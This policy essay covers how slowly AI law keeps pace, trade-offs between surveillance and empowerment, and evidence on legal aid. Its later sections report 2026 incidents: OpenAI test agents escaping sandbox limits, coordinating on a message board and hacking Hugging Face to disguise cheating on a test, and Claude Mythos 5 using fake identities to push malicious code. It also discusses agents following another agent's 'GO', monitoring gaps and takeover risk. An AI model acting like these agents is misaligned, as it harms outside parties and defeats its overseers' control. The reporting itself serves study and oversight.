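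Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that tests overstate what models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, it would give lawmakers only about 20 extra months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly in real work than in tests.

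The danger also depends on which obstacles stop an attacker. AI that can complete longer computer tasks adds little to a biological attack if the attacker still can't keep cells alive, while a small improvement might complete the one step that used to stop a hacker. The formula shows how much the technology may change before a law regulating it is in place, so it is better read as a warning against writing today's abilities into a statute than as a forecast of harm.

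### Faster progress at Anthropic

The doubling time may be getting shorter, because AI now helps build better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening at the company. METR staff spent over eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment for the work.

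METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it in the coming year.

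Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion. A doubling of pace is still the most likely reading of the evidence. If it applied equally to task length, a seven-month doubling time would fall to three and a half months, and growth during three years of lawmaking would rise from 35-fold to about 1,250-fold.

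Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the finding implies a far larger increase in researchers' own productivity (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra reasons that progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve times.

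Cotra warns that if such gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, long before a typical statute could take effect. The extrapolation assumes that progress on checkable tasks carries over to choosing good research questions, which METR's November tests give reason to doubt. But governments can't assume that this reason for doubt will still hold in three years.

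Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the company's public assessment of whether it had met that threshold changed within months. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less certain, and that METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

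A legislator who relied on the August report would have been out of date by November, about three months later, and even the EU's quick amendment took eight months. Nagar and Eaves recommend that governments place technical staff close to AI developers, because the information officials receive may be months or years old. Their main example is Britain's AI Security Institute. Such staff help governments notice changes sooner, but they don't speed up legislation.

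Legislators can shorten the second delay by dividing the work with a regulator. A statute could settle who may block a model, for which kinds of harm, on what evidence and with what right of appeal, because these questions most need public consent. The regulator could then revise the tests and thresholds every few months within those limits. Amodei's proposal would allow this, but the James Madison Institute warns that any power to hold back models will become a political tool for later administrations. Published tests would at least let a court check whether a decision followed them. Nobody outside the government and the companies concerned can check decisions against the August 2026 framework, because its terms are secret.

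## Whether adaptation gives people power or puts them under control

A government that can't keep up with what people do with AI can watch and restrict them, or it can give better tools to people and the institutions that protect them. Either course could narrow the gap between fast individuals and slow institutions, but the first does so by increasing the government's control over people.

### What each course costs

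The first four tools in the table restrict people, and the last four equip or protect them.

| Tool | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for powerful models | Links each user to a real person | Anonymity for whistleblowers and dissidents; a database worth stealing |
| Monitoring of use | Can reveal a plan before anyone carries it out | Strangers read innocent people's questions |
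| Limits on open-weight models | Stops users from removing safeguards | Everyone depends on a few companies |
| Staged access | Gives defenders a head start | Others wait, and somebody has to decide who counts as a defender |
| Public access to AI | Gives people with little money a capable model | Public funds, and some misuse |
| Legal aid by AI | Helps people assert their rights | Some bad advice, and more work for courts |
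| Liability after the fact | Leaves harmless users alone | Comes too late for victims of a catastrophe |
| Stronger defences | Protect people whoever the attacker is | Often slow and expensive to install |

Monitoring AI use to catch people planning mass killings would harm many innocent users, mainly because such plotters are so rare. Suppose a billion people use AI and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. A monitoring program that catches 99 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000 would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people. If each flag took 20 minutes to check, fewer than 200 full-time staff could check them all in a year, so the labour is affordable. The more serious problem is that the staff would read a million innocent people's conversations, and many other users might stop asking about poisons or a violent partner. A company that deletes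 the conversations it finds harmless does far less damage than one that passes every flag to the police.

Restrictions also tend to lead to more restrictions. Someone planning harm who knows that a company monitors its model can download an open-weight one instead, so monitoring strengthens the case for limiting open-weight models too. But those are the only models that neither a company nor a government can switch off. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access to them for 19 days.

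That episode also shows that identity checks can preserve access. With them, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans, since the order concerned only foreigners.

Liability is also limited because people can pay only what they have. Someone with $50,000 who causes $5 million of damage can pay for 1 per cent of it. A government could require users of powerful agents to buy insurance, but then anyone whom insurers refused to cover could not use the agents, even though liability is meant to leave people free.

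How much restriction is justified depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. No court can reverse a deliberate epidemic, which is why Bostrom considers preventive policing. But a council can reject a bad objection to a building project, and a court can dismiss a worthless lawsuit, so there is little reason to monitor everyone who might file either.

### A right to AI as good as the government's

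Amodei proposes that any person or organisation facing adverse government action, such as a lawsuit or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as any the government is allowed to use in that action. Under this rule, nobody would have to prove which model an official had actually used.

Amodei suggests three possible foundations in American law, which would protect different people. The Sixth Amendment guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes, so it wouldn't help someone losing a benefit. The Administrative Procedure Act governs federal agencies, so it wouldn't bind a city. Constitutional due process applies to every level of government, but courts weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost and have not recognised a general right to a free lawyer in civil cases. AI might change that calculation because it is much cheaper than a lawyer. A new statute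 would be clearer than any of these because it could specify who pays.

Judges could enforce the right by postponing a hearing or overturning a decision when the government had better AI, but they would need a way to compare the two sides. An agency might use the same model as a citizen and still have private databases, software built around its own rules and a thousand times as much computing time. Security agencies may also use secret models, which they would have to share under supervision or stop using in such cases. The government could also take away the access it owed people, as it did in June.

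Even a capable model can give bad advice. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tests 23 chatbots on questions drawn from cases in which courts found that someone had practised law without authorisation. Developers trained early chatbots to avoid giving legal advice, but have since changed popular models to refuse less often. The paper concludes that people who rely on this advice have too little protection and too few remedies. A client can sue a lawyer who carelessly misses a deadline, so a right to AI advice would need to include a similar remedy for chatbot errors.

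A record of how officials used AI may help people more than access to an equally good model. Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* describes how staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. A court found the cuts unconstitutional, partly because the conversation with ChatGPT made the government's discriminatory motive clear. The people who lost grants could use ChatGPT too, but they were helped by evidence of how officials had made the decision and by a judge with the power to reverse it.

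Such evidence may matter even more when the motive is less obvious. Federal courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026), legal scholars have assumed that humans make the decisions under review, and AI may raise problems that existing doctrine can't handle. If agencies had to disclose how they used AI, judges could examine that use.

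### Closing the data-broker loophole

American police usually need a warrant to search someone's private records, but agencies can buy much of the same information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. Amodei wants to close this loophole. It is older than AI, but AI can reveal far more from data about millions of people than human analysts could.

Congress could require a warrant whenever an agency wants to buy data that it would need a warrant to seize. Judges could then exclude evidence bought unlawfully. But this would protect only people whose cases reached court, and an agency might use the data just to decide whom to watch. An independent inspector would therefore need access to the agency's purchase records. The agency might also avoid the rule by paying a contractor for a risk score instead of the underlying data. Even if the rule worked, investigators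 might miss a dangerous person whom bought data would have revealed.

Closing the loophole would make the right to AI advice more valuable. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, uses a story in which a tenant and her landlord both consult AI before a small claims hearing. The landlord tells the AI that he made a mistake, but is reluctant to admit it in the case. The law normally keeps such a confession confidential when it is made to a lawyer, but doesn't automatically protect one made to a chatbot. If an agency could buy people's conversations with their AI advisers, giving everyone an adviser would strengthen the agency too.

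### Tracing harmful actions while keeping most use anonymous

Dean Ball starts from the principle that people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means some loss of security and economic growth, and should in return take responsibility for misuse. He accepts that a small category of serious risks needs collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible. He also wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations over centralised power where it can.

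Ball's principle of "bounded legibility" is meant to combine responsibility with privacy. When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, the action should be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. But people should be free to use AI anonymously in many other settings, because free expression requires anonymity. Ball says this will take new institutions, but he does not yet design them.

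Most people who see a car's number plate can't tell who owns the car, but the police can find out after a crash. An AI agent could likewise carry a code when it moved money, ordered chemicals or controlled machinery, and a registrar could reveal the owner only if a court ordered it. Asking a chatbot a question would require no code. Legislators would have to list the actions that need one, set the standard for a court order, and require banks and suppliers to refuse agents without a code. Because those businesses would do most of the enforcement, the scheme could cover open-weight models. Anyone could still run an agent privately without a code, but a bank would refuse to deal with it.

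Hackers would avoid this check because they break in instead of asking for permission. Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. The thieves who robbed Binance hijacked one of its own AI tools, so a code on that tool would have identified Binance, the victim. Sometimes nobody intends the harm. Ball mentions a recent incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorisation. The law would have to decide whether such operators are always liable or only when they were careless.

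Officials could also expand what counts as a high-stakes action. For example, an official tired of complaints might classify a large number of AI-written objections as high-stakes and demand to know who sent them. So the law would need a narrow definition that officials could not expand by themselves. Tracing, like laws against murder, would also do little to stop an attacker who is willing to die.

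### Dividing power over AI

Like Ball, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to balance power, but *The Digital Gorilla* gives a more detailed list of ways to do it. They treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They claim that these systems now exercise power that used to belong to human institutions, not that AI is a person. Following Madison, they would divide authority over AI between local and central bodies, each able to check the others.

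They describe most of their tools by analogy with existing institutions. The table adds likely enforcers and weaknesses.

| Proposal | Likely enforcer | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Communities can veto an AI system after assessing its effects | Local councils or voters | A few neighbours block something useful |
| People can override AI in high-stakes decisions | Officials, with appeal to a court | Busy officials approve whatever the AI recommends |
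| AI's authority to decide expires unless somebody renews it | Legislatures | Renewal becomes a formality |
| An independent body can demand documents and punish abuses | The body itself | The government appoints its allies |
| AI may not decide certain matters, such as asylum claims | Courts | AI writes the decision and an official signs it |
| The public has AI that private companies don't control | A public agency | It falls behind commercial models, or the government shapes its answers |

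These tools would need different kinds of law. A city might create a local veto by ordinance, a body that can demand documents would need a statute, and a lasting ban on automated asylum decisions might need constitutional protection. The tools would also take time to create and use. A country that adopted all of them might protect its citizens well but respond too slowly to an attack.

Expiry dates reduce that problem because they let a government act quickly but make it justify its action later. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues worry about emergency uses of AI, such as contact-tracing apps and predictive policing, that continue after a crisis and become normal. If the withdrawal of Anthropic's models had expired after 14 days, officials would have had to explain why they needed the last five days.

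People also need a quick way to reverse an automated decision. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled because of Covid-19. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and a public outcry forced ministers to return to teachers' assessments. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use this case to argue that a failed AI system can't explain itself or promise to reform, so people have to repair the damage to trust. The students needed ministers who could change the decision and who feared the voters, rather than better AI than the government had.

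### A tenant and a city agency

Suppose a city housing agency pays part of a tenant's rent. The agency's software compares her declared income with payroll records and flags her for hiding $4,800 over a year. The agency wants repayment and will end her subsidy unless she requests a hearing within ten days. In fact, another woman with the same name earned half of that income. The tenant earned the other $2,400 but forgot to report it.

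When only the agency has good AI, it can produce a 40-page file in minutes, while the tenant has a search engine and a couple of free evenings. She knows she forgot to report some income, so she assumes the file is right and doesn't notice that the payroll records contain two dates of birth. If she also misses the deadline, she loses without a hearing.

With AI as capable as the agency's, she learns about the deadline immediately. Her AI finds the two dates of birth and drafts a request for a hearing, and the agency drops half its claim.

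| | Only the agency has good AI | Both have equal AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices the mixed-up records | Nobody | The tenant's AI |
| What the agency claims | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| The tenant's savings | $300 | $300 |
| Time needed for a hearing | One unpaid day, if she requests it in time | One unpaid day |
| Who decides the case | An officer employed by the agency | The same officer |

Having AI equal to the agency's has saved her $2,400, but she still can't pay the rest. Her AI can propose that she repay $100 a month for two years, but only the agency can accept. She also loses a day's pay to attend the hearing, while the agency's representative is paid to be there. If the officer rules against her, she can appeal to a court, but she might lose the flat before the court decides.

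Giving every tenant the same AI could also lead to more hearing requests than the agency can handle. Suppose it sends 500 notices a month and can hold 150 hearings. It can keep up if 100 tenants request one, but if AI raises that number to 300, the backlog grows by 150 a month. If the subsidy continues until the hearing, the delay protects tenants and gives the city a reason to hire hearing officers or send fewer doubtful notices. But if the subsidy stops first, the delay can leave a tenant homeless even if she eventually wins. A rule requiring a hearing before the subsidy stops, like the one the US Supreme Court set for welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), could help her more than a better AI model.

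### What legal help has achieved for tenants

Experiments with human lawyers show how much expert help can do. In New York City's Housing Court, 22 per cent of tenants with lawyers had final judgments against them, compared with 51 per cent of those without, according to *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (2024).

A trial in Memphis also shows the limits of legal help. In *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, Caspi and Rafkin (2024) randomly offered a lawyer to 307 tenants facing eviction and compared them with 833 who were not offered one. Having a lawyer reduced the share of tenants with an eviction judgment after 180 days by about 23 percentage points, from 61 per cent. At first, the lawyers could also help tenants apply to an emergency fund that paid overdue rent. After the fund closed in January 2023, lawyers still delayed some quick evictions, but the reduction at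 180 days shrank to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Even perfect AI advice would probably have the same limit, because tenants would still owe the rent.

The Memphis tenants still valued lawyers highly. On average, they would have wanted $691 in cash to give one up, about twice what a lawyer cost, and 63 per cent said they valued lawyers for reducing stress. An AI adviser might offer some of that relief, even to tenants whose eviction it couldn't prevent.

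Helping tenants on a large scale can also raise their rents. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of New York City introducing free legal help for tenants facing eviction. If AI made evictions equally hard to obtain, landlords might also raise rents.

Cheaper help has a weaker record. In a study of a Californian court summarised by LegalAidResearch, tenants who received help only with drafting their response did no better in the end. Tenants in New York, however, did significantly better with "court navigators", who are not lawyers. An Arizona project gave tenants a website with possible defences, text reminders and automatically filled forms. It improved neither attendance nor results overall, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ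 tenants* (2025), and Hispanic tenants became more likely to face an eviction order. The researchers suggest that some tenants resisted enough to provoke the landlord but not enough to win. None of these projects used today's AI, which can answer follow-up questions, but a chatbot also offers mostly drafting and information.

### Whether AI has improved results

AI has clearly helped some people. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* reports that Lynn White, a Californian tenant behind on rent, lost a jury trial over her eviction. She then used ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to find possible errors by the judge, and got the eviction overturned. By contrast, a defence lawyer in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI. The court threw out the case, which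 the defence lawyer thought a lawyer could have won.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) collects Reddit users' accounts of using AI for legal problems. Users reported a favourable outcome in 50 per cent of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8 per cent where the opponent had one. People may be more likely to post about a success, so these figures are a poor measure of how often AI helps. Still, the difference is consistent with the idea that AI helps less against a stronger opponent.

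Court records show no clear improvement for people without lawyers. Law360 reports that they won fewer than 1 per cent of American federal cases before ChatGPT and still do. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* describes a small rise in settlements as a hopeful sign, but says it is unclear whether AI caused it. AI also strengthens the companies that sue individuals. The paper cites evidence that companies use AI to file debt-collection lawsuits, many of which they hope to win because the defendant never responds.

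*The New Pro Se* finds that plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the probably AI-written cases that ended in a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 per cent of the others. But there were only 47 such AI cases, of which plaintiffs won three, and that sample is far too small to show that AI made winning less likely. The study suggests that chatbots are good at adding citations but worse at building a plausible claim from a person's own facts, which is what federal courts look for. Even if the chance of winning stays the same, more people may win because more file.

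The best evidence on benefits concerns the people who help claimants. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions about American benefit programmes. Seeing a chatbot's answers raised their accuracy by an estimated 40 per cent on average, and by more on difficult questions. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County, about 65 per cent of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, though use declined over time. Nava, the company that built the chatbot, led the evaluation, and the published results don't show whether more families received benefits. Better answers could still matter a great deal, since Americans leave an estimated $228 billion in benefits unclaimed each year.

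AI advice can't help tenants who never respond to a lawsuit. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that more than half of tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles County in 2023 filed no answer. Landlords won about a third of cases by default judgment because the tenant hadn't responded. Nearly 92 per cent of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14 per cent of tenants.

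A court can protect these tenants by checking the landlord's paperwork more carefully. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tool that compares each case with the legal requirements and cites the relevant documents for a human reviewer. In a study with 66 law students, it reduced errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on requirements that involved long document searches. The students had more time and resources than court staff, so the tool might help a busy court even more, provided that staff still check its citations. Stanford researchers are now piloting the tool with the Los Angeles court. *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), a separate registered trial there, will measure whether more tenants file answers and fewer lose by default. It is due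 to end in December 2027.

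## Human misuse and loss of control compared

Tracing an AI agent's actions to its owner helps most when the owner chose those actions. Twice in July 2026, agents attacked real people or organisations when nobody had asked them to. Anyone who thinks human moral and social limits are the main danger has to account for those cases as well as crimes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. A computer break-in therefore counts as malicious use if a criminal ordered it and as a malfunction if an AI agent did it without being asked, even when the victim's loss is the same.

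### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both limits and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

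*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached internal credentials, a database and five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to its users.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most had already obtained answers improperly, and METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent got its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

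OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and training may have reinforced their habit of cheating. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company, but went ahead after another posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

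People made mistakes too. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. OpenAI had a program that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer and discovered three days later that its own agents were responsible.

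### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of seven models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, ten of which included a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

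The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

A possible defence of the model is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often gave this reason but justified it badly. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats alignment failures as one cause of the incident and adds that test environments must prevent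 harm even when a model misbehaves. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unauthorised actions affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

Anthropic has also reported four earlier incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and more safeguards are running.

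Newer Claude models overstep less often. In a simulation of one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models. Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to better training, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). However, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model overstepped more often than two of its predecessors.

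### What incident counts can show

| Case in 2026 | Who chose the target | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | A North Korean group, according to the FBI | More than $6.3 billion stolen |
| Website breaches | One hacker | Break-ins at more than 100 companies |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | Credentials and some private data exposed |
| UK institute's test | Mostly Claude Mythos 5 | None found |

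Misuse has clearly done more harm than loss of control in these cases. That supports putting human failings first when describing 2026, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because agents are becoming more capable and people are giving them more work.

Very rare behaviour by agents adds up when there are enough agents, as it does with malicious people. If companies ran 100 million agent tasks a day and one in 100 million went as badly as the worst run in the UK test, there would be one such case a day with no malicious person involved. Nobody has measured that rate. Milli Chronicle (2026) describes a collection of cases from ordinary use, including a system that deleted and archived large numbers of emails against explicit instructions, which is far less serious than the worst run in the UK test.

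Databases of AI incidents can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happened. They are a poor guide to the proportions of different harms, partly because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can record it, and a company that doesn't search may have nothing to report. The $6.3 billion at Binance was hard to overlook, but other incidents are easier to miss. When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins, it found three incidents and missed a fourth, from January, which it discovered in August. It then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious.

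Suppose a database contains 990 cases of human misuse and 10 in which an AI agent acted without being asked, so agent cases make up 1 per cent of the total. If the database captures half of all misuse but only one in 20 agent cases, the true figures are 1,980 and 200, and agent cases make up about 9 per cent.

The cause can also be unclear at first. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents, so anyone recording the attack that day could easily have filed it as an ordinary crime. Researchers must also decide whether to count the UK test as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Even from a perfect count, they would learn little about catastrophes, since a thousand small frauds can matter less than one epidemic.

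### Estimates of extinction risk

Incidents can't settle the question, so people turn to expert judgement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade, according to Franzen. This figure doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, separately estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI that does not share human values and one in 30 from engineered pandemics, including those caused without AI.

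Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median participant with a strong forecasting record put it at about 0.4 per cent. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and today's agents.

Sceptics have good reasons to discount all such numbers. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can check whether a forecaster's 10 per cent estimates come true 10 per cent of the time. People who think AI could kill everyone are also more likely to choose careers in AI safety, so a survey of that field will find more worry than a survey of other experts. And most estimates involve several guesses multiplied together, as in this invented example:

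| Step | Worried forecaster | Sceptical forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI powerful enough within a decade | 70% | 40% |
| It pursues goals that conflict with human survival | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 50% | 30% |
| The result is extinction, not a lesser disaster | 60% | 30% |
| All four | 10.5% | 0.7% |

The sceptic's answers are not extreme, yet the final figure is about 15 times lower. The same uncertainty applies to very low estimates. A person who puts the risk at one in a million must be very confident about at least one step, and Franzen's belief that a powerful AI would value humanity is not strong enough evidence to justify that confidence.

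Estimates of extinction risk can dominate any comparison of expected deaths. Righetti's scenario of AI-assisted biological attacks by individuals and small groups implied about 14,000 deaths a year, or 140,000 over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, a one in 57,000 chance of extinction over the same decade would produce the same number of expected deaths. An estimate above that for extinction from loss of control would make loss of control look worse than this kind of misuse. The ranking would then depend on the probability of extinction, which is the hardest figure to check.

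### How human failings cause loss of control

In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. If they are right, competition between companies could produce an AI that nobody controls, even if nobody wanted to harm anyone. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes the charge more serious.

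In September, before the statement appeared, Anthropic wrote that safety must improve faster than capabilities, and that it supports slowing frontier model development in a coordinated way that others can verify. A commentary in University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* welcomes the idea but calls it "difficult to apply unilaterally", though it suggests that a few braver companies might have to go first.

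Both sides describe the same race, in which a company that waits alone loses ground. But any company in the race can make this argument, including one that doesn't want to slow down. OpenAI's response to the July incident shows that a company can do something alone. It paused one kind of training on models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI stayed in the race despite the pause, and people were using its new GPT-6 Astra model by October.

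Rivalry may have contributed to the July incidents, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the UK institute, a public body with no model to sell, also ran dangerous tests without watching them closely enough. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The pacing problem therefore affects even an institution whose job is to follow AI closely. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the recent incidents involved different failures but had one in common: "they weren't being monitored."

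Such an incident requires both a misbehaving agent and careless staff, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it was the humans' fault. Suppose an agent would attack outsiders in 20 per cent of tests, and staff leave 10 per cent of tests unguarded. If the two are independent, 2 per cent of tests end in a real attack. Either a better-behaved agent or more careful staff would have prevented all of these attacks, so it is more useful to ask which is easier to fix. OpenAI found that using its public product's instructions and software could make its agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

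This makes it harder to assess the claim that human failings come first. If those failings include carelessness and rivalry, they contributed to every case here, but the claim is then almost impossible to refute, because people build and run every AI system. If the claim means that most of the danger would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient, the July incidents count against it, because agents that followed their instructions would not have attacked anyone.

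### How misuse and loss of control lead to each other

A person can also cause loss of control deliberately or recklessly. Someone could release an agent built on an open-weight model, give it its own money, and instruct it to keep copying itself to new computers. The release would be misuse, but if the agent spread widely, even that person might be unable to stop it. A court could imprison the person without affecting the agent. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

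Poor control of AI agents also makes misuse easier. An agent that accepts a "GO" from another agent might accept one from a criminal. The thieves who robbed Binance exploited a similar weakness when they hijacked one of its AI tools.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that several harms from AI could together cause a catastrophe even if none would do so alone. Bales rules out the usual story of an AI takeover by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues its goals without limit.

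The argument has three parts. First, AI causes several harms, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, dangerous weapons, accidents and lower wages. Second, these harms interact, so together they do much more damage than they would separately. Third, the combined damage is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

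Suppose a cyberattack that closes hospitals would cause 100 deaths in a normal week, and an epidemic would cause 1,000 with the hospitals open. If both happen at once and the closures raise the epidemic's toll by half, 1,600 people die instead of 1,100. The cyberattack might be a crime and the epidemic a laboratory accident, in which case the extra 500 deaths result from misuse and malfunction together.

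Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence. Interactions can also reduce harm, as when a first attack frightens a government into repairing its hospitals' computers before an epidemic arrives. The Harvard Crimson reports that Dean Ball predicts "much" of the governance of frontier AI will be "built in a state of crisis". A crisis can speed up reform, but it also leaves officials less time and money for the next crisis. The last part of Bales's argument is the weakest, because many harms can combine into a terrible decade without destroying humanity's future.

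### Remedies that help with both, and remedies that conflict

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and checking outside code | Stops some criminals | Stops some stray agents |
| Watching agents as they work | Catches some criminals, though not those who run their own open-weight models | Catches agents that exceed their task |
| Training models to obey more strictly | Makes them more useful to criminals | Keeps them within their instructions |
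| Training models to refuse on their own judgement | Prevents some crimes | May lead them to resist correction |
| Releasing open-weight models | Helps attackers and defenders | Lets more people study flaws, but nobody can recall a faulty model |
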